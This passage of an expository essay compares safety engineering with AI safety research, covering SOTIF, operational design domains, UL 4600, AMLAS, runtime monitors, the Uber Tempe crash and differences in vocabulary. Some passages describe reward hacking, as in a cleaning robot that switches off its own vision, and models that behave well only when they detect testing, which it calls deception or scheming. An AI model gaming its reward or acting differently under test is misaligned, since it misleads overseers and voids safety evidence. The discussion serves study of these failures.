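| **Known** | An adult crosses in clear daylight, and tests show that the detector finds them | A person crosses under an umbrella, and tests show that the detector misses them |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a costume that nobody has tested, and the detector would find them | Someone crosses carrying a large mirror, which nobody has thought of, and the detector would miss them |

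The bottom row is necessarily artificial, since a developer who wrote down such a scenario would then know about it. The aim is to shrink the hazardous areas and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Developers define the conditions of use, look for triggering conditions, build scenarios around them and turn these into tests. If a test shows a hazard, they can change the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver.

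According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios. They must also consider whether a scenario and its triggering condition tend to occur together. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and, averaged over all weather, 5% of pedestrians have an umbrella up. Because people mostly put up umbrellas when it rains, close to 5% of encounters involve both rain and an umbrella, about ten times the 0.5% found by multiplying the two rates.

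Evidence about unknown scenarios has to come from statistical testing, and the arithmetic of 1993 applies here too. Uber's cars had driven the 18-kilometre Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if the software had never changed and no operator had intervened, that record would have supported, with 95% confidence, only a claim of fewer than one death per 300,000 km. The rate on American roads was roughly one death per 140 million km.

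Uber, however, knew that people might cross away from crosswalks, as the woman did. It trained its operators to expect this, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered it routinely. Uber relied on an operator to deal with the danger.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend an automated system to work. It usually specifies the roads, area, speeds, weather and light. PED-1 includes a narrow one: daylight, a dry road and a speed of 50 km/h or less. A developer can make a weak detector safer by narrowing its ODD, since a car that never drives at night does not need to find pedestrians in the dark. A narrow ODD also makes testing easier.

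Uber's ODD in Tempe consisted of mapped urban and rural routes, excluding highways, at up to 72 km/h (45 mph). It excluded heavy rain and snow but allowed driving at night, so the car was within its ODD when the woman crossed. A daylight-only rule would have kept the car off the road that evening, but Uber could not have used the ODD to exclude people who cross away from crosswalks, because an ODD restricts the car's operation and does not control pedestrians.

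A system also needs a way to stay inside its ODD. Uber's software could not start self-driving outside a mapped route, and engineers can test that restriction with ordinary methods. The operator was responsible for keeping to the weather limits. A car without an operator would have to recognise heavy rain, perhaps with another trained model that could also be wrong. Defining the limits is even harder for general-purpose models, whose users may ask them almost anything.

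### UL 4600

In 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, mainly self-driving cars. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and how the company learns from incidents. It doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test kilometres.

Most of the standard consists of prompts, or topics that the safety case has to address. Developers must always address some prompts but may omit others with a good reason. The standard also lists pitfalls, such as relying on a human to notice a rare failure. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers the prompts and whether its arguments are sound.

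For the pedestrian detector, such a checklist leads to questions like these:

- Do the training images include people in wheelchairs, in costumes and partly behind parked cars?
- How did the team find and correct wrongly marked images?
- What does the car do if dirt covers part of the camera?
- Who decides whether to restrict the cars after a near miss?

A checklist lets a new team learn from other people's mistakes, though it can't guarantee that the team has thought of everything. The Tempe crash suggests that such a list would be useful, because Uber had overlooked fairly ordinary questions.

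Under UL 4600, developers should also use safety performance indicators to check their claims after launch. Adler and Klaes (2022) describe these in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* as measurements attached to particular claims or assumptions in the safety case. Suppose the case claims that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 200. The cars could record each time the radar tracks something later identified as a person the detector missed. If these records show that the detector missed 1 pedestrian in 100, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The records might also show that most of the missed people were carrying umbrellas. This method cannot count people missed by both the detector and the radar.

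### AMLAS, stage by stage

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, while AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) concentrates on the trained component. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the safety case. The following example shows how a team might apply the stages to the pedestrian detector, with illustrative figures.

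1. **Scoping.** The team works out what the detector contributes to the safety of the car. PED-1 allows the braking system to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies. The team gives half of this allowance to the detector, which may then miss 1 pedestrian in 200, and gives it 0.15 seconds to report each one.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team writes requirements that someone can test on the model. One covers performance: the detector shall report at least 199 of every 200 pedestrians in the car's path in time. Another covers robustness: it shall do so for people of any height, in a wheelchair or under an umbrella, and with the sun low in the sky. The safety case must argue that a detector which meets these requirements will do its part in meeting PED-1.
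3. **Data.** The team specifies what the images must contain and checks whether they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It divides them into three sets, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for the verification in stage 5.
4. **Learning.** The developers train several networks, compare them on their own test set and record why they chose one. They might reject the most accurate network because it takes 0.3 seconds per image.
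5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have not used. If it finds the pedestrian in time in 600 independent emergencies out of 600, the result supports the limit of 1 in 200 with 95% confidence. To make the same claim about wheelchair users alone, the team needs 600 emergencies that involve wheelchair users.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car and repeat the tests there, because the camera may sit at a different height from the one that took the training images. They also decide how the car will notice conditions outside its ODD, such as dusk, and what it will do then.

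A team that fails at one stage goes back to an earlier one. For instance, if the detector misses umbrellas in stage 5, the team may have to collect more images and retrain the detector.

AMLAS gives AI developers and safety engineers a shared sequence of steps and connects a test score to a hazard on the road. Specifying a pedestrian is still difficult, because in stage 2 the team must rely on judgement to argue that its list of conditions is long enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the evidence takes a great deal of work to produce and that AMLAS has little software support. AMLAS also concentrates on development and does not fully cover models that keep learning in use.

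### Whether an AI component can have an integrity level

PED-1 requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The detector is part of the PED-1 function, so its developers need to know whether it can also be assigned a SIL.

Braband and Schäbe see no obstacle to assigning a safety integrity level (SIL) to a system that contains a neural network. Analysts choose a SIL by asking what happens if a control system fails, regardless of what is inside it. Braband and Schäbe think that assistance systems would normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. The Tempe crash is a reason for caution about that exception, because the operator could have braked at any time and the crash still happened. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well the more rarely it fails.

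It is harder to show that the component has achieved its level. For hardware, engineers use a failure rate, λ. In 2019 Putzer proposed a similar measure for AI, λ_AI, but Braband and Schäbe object that the proposal has no concise definition.

The objection is serious. Everyone can agree on when a relay has failed, but calculating the failure rate λ_AI for the detector requires first deciding whether to count missed images or missed people. A team could settle this for one model in one operational design domain (ODD), but the figure would not apply to another car on other streets.

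The standards committees could instead have extended the tables of techniques in IEC 61508. A new table might recommend certain checks on training data at SIL 1 and stricter ones at SIL 3. Adler and Klaes examined this idea in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and found two problems with it.

One problem is that AI techniques ought to be as effective as the techniques for ordinary software at the same safety integrity level (SIL), but the standards give no figure for a committee to compare a new technique against. The other problem is that trained models perform too poorly for the strictest levels. Adler and Klaes compare typical misclassification rates, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, with the SIL 4 target of 1 failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. This argument is weaker than the first, because a misclassified image does not always lead to a failure on demand.

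The first argument also counts against the existing tables, and Ladkin had made much the same complaint about conventional software. But conventional software has at least been used for decades, while a new table for AI would be based only on its committee's opinions.

Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with a safety case. The developers would first argue that ordinary software could not reasonably do the job and that they had limited the consequences of the model's errors. They would then argue that they had reduced the probability of dangerous errors as far as reasonably practicable, and that this probability met a stated target. On this view, PED-1 can keep its SIL, but the developers cannot show that the detector meets it just by following a list.

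### A conventional monitor around the model

Engineers can avoid much of this dispute by not relying on the model for safety. Ladkin describes the challenge as how to encapsulate "black box" software in a critical system. One common way is to add a monitor, a conventional program that checks what the model does and, when something looks dangerous, stops the system or substitutes a safe output. The safety bag in IEC 61508 works like this.

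*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* explains that the monitor takes over the safety integrity level the model would have needed, so developers can treat the model as if it had no safety role. They must show that the monitor is sufficiently independent of the model, so that a single cause cannot disable both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other.

The method works well when a simple rule can distinguish safe behaviour from dangerous behaviour. If a model sets a warehouse robot's speed, a few lines of code can enforce a maximum. Adler and Klaes point out that such simple protection has a drawback, because a robot that is always slow gets less done. Slowing the robot only when a person is near would be better, but the monitor would then have to detect where people are.

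This limit applies to the pedestrian detector. Its most dangerous error is to report an empty road when somebody is there. A monitor can recognise that error only if it can find the person, which is the task the engineers needed a trained model for. A monitor that braked for every obstacle on the radar would bring back the needless stops for cardboard boxes.

A second trained detector can still help if it uses different sensors and different training data. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. But if they share a camera, and the same sun glare causes half of each detector's misses, both will miss the same person in at least 0.5% of cases, 50 times as many. The second detector is also a trained model, so its developers face the same questions about evidence.

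Volvo's emergency braking could have served as such a second system in Tempe. Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, which was also a failure of independence. Uber looked for a solution only after the fatal crash, when it moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands and left the factory system on.

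### What to argue and how to show it

By 2022 these documents had settled several points that ISO 26262 left open. Safety engineers had a recognised category for harm that occurs without a fault, and developers of automated cars were expected to state an ODD. The safety case had also gained wide support. Adler and Klaes report that most German carmakers and their suppliers had joined research projects that used one, although makers of factory, farm and mining machinery had almost entirely neglected safety cases.

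The common complaint about these documents is that they specify what developers should argue but not how to show that it is true. Braband and Schäbe make this complaint about the 2019 draft of UL 4600, whose preface warned that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds a similar gap in ISO 21448. The standard requires developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is small enough and suggests 16 methods for evaluating it, but provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios remain or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are also circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour through insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then define both of these by their contribution to hazardous behaviour.

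The complaint is fair, but the committees had few alternatives. Nobody had evidence that any particular set of tests makes a detector safe enough, and a made-up threshold would have given developers a number to meet without making anyone safer. Leaving the method open also lets developers use better techniques as they appear.

A safety case also shifts difficulty to the assessor. At an ExamAI workshop, industry experts, accident insurers and standards specialists worried that two auditors might judge the same safety case differently. There were no agreed criteria for accepting one, and few people know enough about both safety engineering and data science to assess it. Some participants also expected a checklist to be quicker and cheaper. Committees have since written documents specifically about AI, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, and in October 2025 ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision.

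## The same words with different meanings, 2016 to 2025

Because few assessors know both fields, safety engineers and data scientists often have to judge a safety case for a trained model together. Many of the words they share mean different things to them. A data scientist who says a model has passed "validation", for example, may mean only that the developers used some of their images to choose its settings. The shared vocabulary grew after 2016, when more AI researchers began to describe their work in the language of safety.

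### From accidents to alignment

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace concern about AI safety to the mid-2000s, when it centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. Researchers wanted to keep such a system under control and ensure it benefited humanity. Nobody had built one, so researchers had nothing to test and regulators had no product to approve.

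In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on accidents in existing machine learning because they thought that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as a move towards practical ways of engineering AI systems.

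The paper's main example is a fictional robot that cleans offices. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a numerical reward from a formula that its designers wrote, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Five things can go wrong:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
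- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- **Unsafe exploration.** It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It moves to a factory, where habits that were harmless in an office are dangerous.

A safety engineer would recognise all of these, but would probably deal with the vase differently. The engineer would list what the robot could damage in a particular building and write a requirement for each hazard. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could list every kind of "vase", so they looked for a general solution. One simple idea is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

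total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the office at the start, s is its current state, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But a robot with this formula would also resist changes that people make, such as moving a chair. The designers could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful too, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

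Many researchers later focused on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that "failure" in AI safety mostly meant a mismatch between the objective designers intended and the one the system was optimised for. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) treats alignment as one of four areas of AI safety, alongside robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", and applies all four to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

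These researchers did not simply adopt the methods of safety engineering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says this is because those methods assume that people have explicitly programmed the system's behaviour, which is much the same reason given in the earlier comparisons with ISO 26262.

Meanwhile, the meaning of "AI safety" kept expanding. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also covers criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) describes the terminology as "fractured".

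### Twelve shared words

The table gives typical meanings, though neither field is entirely consistent.

| Word | In safety engineering | Among AI researchers | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | Often alignment, or the prevention of catastrophes; sometimes any reduction in harm from AI | A carmaker hires an "AI safety" team and assumes that it will analyse the brakes |
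| Hazard | A potential source of harm, such as a moving car with a person in its path | Often a property of the model, or an unusual or hostile input | A team treats umbrellas as the hazard and stops looking once the detector handles them |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Often a type of bad outcome, with no probability attached | A list of 20 "risks" passes for a risk assessment |
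| Threat | Something that could attack or compromise the system | An attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities; sometimes an account of how AI might cause a catastrophe | A team guards the detector against hackers and forgets sun glare |
| Failure | The loss of a required function | Any unintended or harmful behaviour, including pursuit of the wrong objective | Two teams count different events and compare the totals |
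| Robustness | Correct operation despite faults and bad inputs | Steady performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | A buyer assumes that a "robust" detector can cope with a broken camera |
| Reliability | The probability of performing a function for a given time in given conditions | Consistent and accurate output | An analyst enters a 97% test score in a fault tree |
| Verification | Checking that each stage of development meets its specification | Often a proof that a network has one particular property | An assessor takes a "verified" network to be correct in general |
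| Validation | Checking that the finished product meets the real need | Using separate data to choose a model's settings | An assessor accepts a tuning score as evidence about the finished car |
| Evaluation | Judging a product and its evidence against criteria | Measuring what a model can do, often on a shared test | A high score replaces an analysis of the whole car |
| Assurance | Justified confidence in a stated property | The same, but often including fairness and privacy | A certificate about privacy reassures a buyer about braking |
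| Red teaming | In security, a staged attack on an organisation's defences | Attempts to provoke harmful output from a model | A developer reports 300 unsuccessful attempts as a failure rate |

### Hazard, risk and failure

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is about safety cases for the most advanced AI models, uses the safety engineers' definitions of hazard and risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* borrows a different formula:

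Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces its exposure to them, and alignment makes the model itself less hazardous. The hazards include hostile users, unusual situations and a model's tendency to seek power.

Under this scheme, an open umbrella that confuses the pedestrian detector could count as a hazard. Under ISO 21448, the umbrella would be a triggering condition and the hazard would lie in the car's movement. The choice affects what the team does next, because a team that sees the hazard as a car moving towards a person must keep asking what else could prevent the car from braking.

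Safety engineers, too, sometimes define hazards below the level of the whole vehicle. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the example of an error in a model's output, the misclassification of a "slow down" sign in fog. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming against people. Under the engineers' definition, the answer seems to depend on what the system can affect. A badly specified goal could do far more damage in a chemical plant than in a program that recommends music, even if neither system is superintelligent.

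Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first published in March 2023 by the security company Trail of Bits, criticizes writers on AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In her example, the hazard is that a language model produces text biased against some groups. To state this as a risk, an analyst must add a severity, here "critical", and a likelihood, here between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Lists of possible harms omit severity and likelihood, so developers can't use them to decide which problem to fix first.

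The meaning of "failure mode" has also changed. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), it describes how a part goes wrong, such as "reads too low". Amodei and colleagues use it for reward hacking and their other four problems, most of which an FMEA worksheet would list as causes.

### Robustness and reliability

AI researchers and safety engineers sometimes use different words for similar work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that AI researchers' work on noise, outliers and unfamiliar conditions closely resembles work on reliability in aviation and nuclear power.

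Neither property is the same as safety. If valve Y opened by mistake every month and released only steam, it would be unreliable but might not endanger anyone. Uber's software was unsafe even though it held back the brakes as its developers had planned. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), an AI paper, describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry* distinguishes robustness from resiliency, the ability to fail safely, and argues that AI safety research did not explicitly aim for resiliency. Safety engineers consider resiliency very important. A plant that shuts down whenever a sensor reading looks strange can be safe without being very robust. Some AI systems can't be made safe simply by shutting them down. For example, a driverless car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

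### Validation and verification

"Validation" has caused confusion because AI developers and medical researchers have used it to mean different things. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes the AI usage from definitions that the statistician Brian Ripley set out in 1996. Developers fit a model's parameters to a training set, use a validation set to tune choices such as the size of the network, and keep a test set for judging the finished model. Medical researchers traditionally used "validation" for testing a finished model without changing it.

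In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* on a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They wrote "tuning set" and "validation set" where AI researchers would normally write "validation set" and "test set". Most of the team were AI specialists who used the usual AI terms in other journals. Researchers who later reproduced the study went back to the usual AI terms, so the two papers use "validation set" for different data.

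A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a team trains 20 pedestrian detectors, each of which would find 97% of pedestrians in the long run, and tries them all on a validation set with 1,000 pedestrians. If the detectors' misses are independent, the standard deviation of the scores is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

By luck alone, the best of the 20 detectors will score about 98%. If the team picks that one and reports its score, the detector will appear to miss 2% of pedestrians when it misses 3%. Detectors trained on the same images share many of their misses, so the effect is usually smaller, but an assessor would still be relying on a number that the team selected because it was high. Scoring the chosen detector on a fresh test set avoids the problem.

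In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency pointed out that developers often use "validation" to mean preparing data or tuning a model. The agency uses the word to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of medical device regulators, makes tuning a separate stage before verification and validation. Walston and colleagues suggest calling the validation set a "tuning set", which would remove most of the confusion with almost no effort.

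"Verification" can mislead in a similar way. A researcher may call the detector "verified" after proving that a slight change in brightness never alters its answer for one particular image, even if the team has not checked the training data against a specification.

### Evaluation and assurance

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) compares three communities. AI researchers mostly evaluate models, software engineers check the quality of whole systems, and people who work on governance assess effects on society. The paper proposes "evaluation" as the general term for all this work. It defines testing as running a system with specified inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. Risk assessment deals with events that could cause harm, while impact assessment covers wider and longer-term effects.

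Xia and Zhu give the example of a model that recognises objects while a car parks. A good score on recognition does not make parking safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid the objects the model recognises. The proposed definition of testing fits this example better than it fits a language model, because one question to a language model may have thousands of acceptable answers.

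AI researchers also use evaluations to find out what a model can do at its best, including whether it can help someone make a weapon. Safety engineers are usually more interested in how badly a system can perform. "Performance in the evaluation" may therefore mean the best result to a researcher and the worst to an engineer.

The meaning of "assurance" has changed much less. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, defines AI assurance in terms of "justified confidence", a phrase from international standards for software assurance. But NTIA applies the phrase to "trustworthy" operation, which includes privacy and fairness, so a buyer has to ask which property the confidence is about.

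### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message and adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, to guard against noise on the line. Bob repeats the calculation to catch accidental changes. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code based on a secret key to stop the attacker.

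The pedestrian detector needs both kinds of protection too. Suppose 1 clothing pattern in 10,000 makes a person invisible to it. If people choose their clothes without thinking about the detector, it misses about 1 person in 10,000 for this reason. But somebody who wants to cause a crash could search for such a pattern and wear it every time. The team's estimate from ordinary streets would be correct, but it wouldn't protect against this person.

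Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that communities define "safety" and "security" differently. Khlaaf, for instance, defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world.

The two distinctions often give the same result, but not when a criminal persuades a language model to write malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat this as a security problem because the criminal acted deliberately. By Khlaaf's definition it is also a safety problem, because the output harms people outside the system. If a company has separate safety and security departments, each could expect the other to deal with it.

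### Khlaaf's criticism

Khlaaf mainly argues that AI developers have confused safety with alignment. She compares the usual definition of alignment, in which a system's goals and behaviour match human values, with the engineering definition of a system requirement, which translates what stakeholders want into functions. What stakeholders want depends on their values, so alignment is one kind of system requirement.

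Safety engineers treat requirements of this sort as the start of their work. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet this requirement and still cut in front of someone, so the engineers add a safety requirement that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A driver behind who braked at that limit would slow by about 7 km/h each second.

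On this view, a developer who shows that a system does what people intended has not shown that it is safe, because the intention may be harmful or the system may cause harm while carrying it out. Khlaaf writes that the confusion has allowed developers to "abdicate safety", and she does not think alignment, as AI researchers define it, should even count as a subset of safety.

Khlaaf also argues that FMEA, which comes from hardware engineering, is unsuitable for learned behaviour, whose failures are systematic and often arise from the system as a whole. She objects to ranking AI harms with scoring methods from computer security, which were designed to rate weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

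Khlaaf makes a similar point about red teaming. In security, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a realistic attack. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful outputs from a language model, which they then retrain. She considers this closer to stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs. She thinks the wording matters because the borrowed terms suggest a rigour that the work may not have.

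Khlaaf acknowledges that it is hard to set a tolerable risk for an AI model's failures and that many checks on conventional software do not transfer to AI. As a partial remedy, she proposes defining operational domains for general-purpose models.

### Testing the criticism

OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) gives Khlaaf some support, since it describes the research as ensuring that systems "operate as intended". But the research also covers systems that meet their specifications and still cause harm. Amodei and colleagues explain that a wrong objective can lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The table separates three situations that the argument tends to treat as one.

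| Situation | Example | AI researchers' view | Safety engineers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not meet its specification | The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50 when the limit is 1 in 200 | Often a robustness problem | A failure or a performance insufficiency |
| The model meets its specification but not its designers' intention | Designers penalise emergency stops, and the driving model learns to swerve instead | Reward hacking, caused by a badly specified objective | An insufficiency of specification |
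| The system does what its designers intended, and someone gets hurt | Uber suppressed hard braking for one second | Probably not an "accident" in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because the designers intended the behaviour | A hazard that the designers should have analysed |

Khlaaf is right about cases like Uber's delay, because if alignment means following the designers' wishes, a perfectly aligned car could still endanger other people. Researchers can avoid this by aligning a system with everyone's values, but then they have to decide how to weigh a passenger's wish to arrive quickly against a cyclist's safety. Safety engineers face the same choice when they decide which risks are acceptable.

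The argument that alignment falls outside safety because it is a requirement is less convincing. Khlaaf's rule about lane boundaries is also a requirement, and it counts as a safety requirement because someone derived it from an analysis of what could hurt people. A developer could derive an alignment requirement the same way. Safety engineering has also had a blind spot about requirements, since ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

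The criticism of FMEA is only partly right, because safety engineers do apply the method beyond hardware. The international standard for it, IEC 60812, covers software and processes that involve people. Khlaaf mentions software FMEA in a footnote but considers it typical of low-level controllers. An engineer could still use FMEA on a pedestrian detector without a random failure rate. The worksheet would list the failure "does not report a person in the car's path", its effect on braking, possible causes such as glare, and whether the radar would catch the error.

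The FMEA worksheet would be less useful for finding combinations of problems like the one that led to the Tempe crash. For these, Khlaaf recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people, software and equipment control one another. FMEA also cannot list everything that might confuse a trained model, but it is a reasonable place to start if nobody treats the result as complete.

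The comparison of red teaming with stress testing overlooks that red teaming involves an opponent. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes red teamers as playing ill-intentioned users. Red teamers can change tactics after each refusal, whereas an engineer load-testing a bridge follows a plan. But Khlaaf is right that red teaming does not measure how well an organisation responds to an attack. It does not give a failure rate either, because red teamers choose inputs that do not resemble normal use.

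In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take Khlaaf's earlier argument further. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety terms and methods with vague alternatives. They argue that this helps speed up military uses of AI by lowering the standards those uses must meet. Vague terms could have that effect, but the vocabulary alone is weak evidence of a motive, because much of it comes from earlier discussions of AGI that had nothing to do with selling military systems.

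### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against settling the vocabulary by treating AI safety as part of safety engineering and adopting the older field's terms. They accept that AI developers can learn from safety engineers and that research on robustness already resembles safety engineering. But they reject the stronger claim that work belongs to AI safety only if it uses engineering methods.

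Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains what the field's main research has in common and whether it helps reduce harm. They argue that the engineering definition does badly on the first test because it leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent systems would have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on alignment, and proposals to license the training of large models. It also does badly on the second, they argue, because it would reduce funding for such work and the influence of the people who do it. They worry particularly about harm from AI systems that act on their own, a kind of harm they think has no precedent in safety engineering.

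They also prefer definitions that include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI, which would bring in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They reject definitions that limit the field to future catastrophes.

Their case is a persuasive defence of theoretical research, but it makes safety engineering look narrower than it is. Regulators have licensed nuclear reactors for decades, and the inquiry into the Tempe crash examined Uber's management as well as its software. A safety engineer would not find a proposal to license AI training strange.

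The comparison of outcomes is also somewhat circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects solely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than one with extra restrictions. That follows if people can estimate the benefits well, but when they can't, a preference for methods that have worked before may prevent more harm.

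### Habli's definition

Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposes that AI safety should mean "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is the traditional engineering definition with AI added. Habli explains the definition part by part, and the table applies each part to the pedestrian detector.

| Part of the definition | Question about the detector |
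|---|---|
| AI | How far does its training specify what counts as a pedestrian, and can anyone explain its answers? |
| Use | On which roads, with which camera and under whose supervision? |
| Caused by | Could the braking program or a driver stop an error from leading to a crash? |
| Harm | Who could suffer physical or psychological injury? |
| Risk | How likely is that injury, and how severe? |
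| Unacceptable | Do pedestrians have a say, or only the people who buy the car? |
| Freedom from | How confident is the developer, and what evidence supports that confidence? |

Habli keeps the traditional emphasis on physical harm but adds psychological harm. He thinks developers must also consider discrimination and threats to democracy, whether or not these belong under "safety". Like Lin and colleagues, he treats malicious harm as a security matter. He also says that some intended harm is justified, such as a surgeon's incision.

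The definition is useful to both fields because it leads AI researchers to consider whose risk they are accepting and safety engineers to look beyond broken parts. It could also cover catastrophes, although Habli criticises what he calls an "unhealthy fixation" on existential threats. The word "use" leaves a gap, because if an AI system caused harm during training, its developers might argue that nobody had used it yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid this gap by also mentioning development.

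### Concepts that one field lacks

Reward hacking has no exact equivalent in safety engineering. "Insufficiency of specification" describes a gap in the requirements, but not the process that finds it. Programmers who overlook a gap may never write code that exploits it, but reinforcement learning tends to find such gaps because it tries huge numbers of actions and reinforces whatever earns more reward.

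Safety engineers also have no established term for a product that behaves well because it is being tested. They know that people can cheat. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. AI researchers worry that a model could acquire similar behaviour through training, without anyone planning it, and they call this deception or scheming. It would undermine the statistics of testing, which depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Nobody has reason to suspect a pedestrian detector of this, but if a model can tell when it is being tested, another million tests might add very little evidence that it is safe.

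AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that society has not set such thresholds for AI, and they object to AI companies and safety organisations setting them instead. Without a target, such as one death every 800 years, a developer can show that a model has become safer but not that it is safe enough.

AI researchers could also make more use of the idea of common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once. Debate is a proposed way to supervise advanced models, in which a second system challenges a model's answers while a person judges the exchange. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the second system is often a copy of the first. A safety engineer would ask whether the copy has the same blind spots, as two detectors that share a camera do. AI researchers know about correlated errors, but analysts who use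 FMEA or fault trees routinely look for shared causes before they count two protections as independent.

### Verbal differences and real disagreements

People can settle some of these differences by choosing their words more carefully. They can call a validation set a tuning set without changing their minds about how to test a model. When they use "verification", "assurance" or "robustness", they mostly need to add what was checked and under which conditions. The dispute over whether an umbrella is a hazard or a triggering condition is also about words, as long as the team still looks for other ways the car could fail to brake.

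The dispute over intention is only partly about words. An AI company that decides for itself what its system should value is answering a question that safety engineers would put to regulators and the people at risk. The fields also disagree about how much anyone can learn from a model before knowing how it will be used. Safety engineers assess risk in a particular setting, because the same detector may be acceptable in a slow warehouse vehicle and dangerous in a car. AI researchers reply that some abilities, such as helping to design a weapon, are dangerous enough to justify testing the model before anyone has chosen an application.

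People disagree most deeply about whether developers should expect an AI system to work against its supervisors. Those who expect this want evidence about the model's internal workings, because good behaviour in tests could be misleading. Those who consider it speculative would rather work on hazards that have already injured people. A shared glossary would help them state their positions, but they would still disagree about what future systems will do.

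## Studies of how far apart the two communities work, 2018 to 2026

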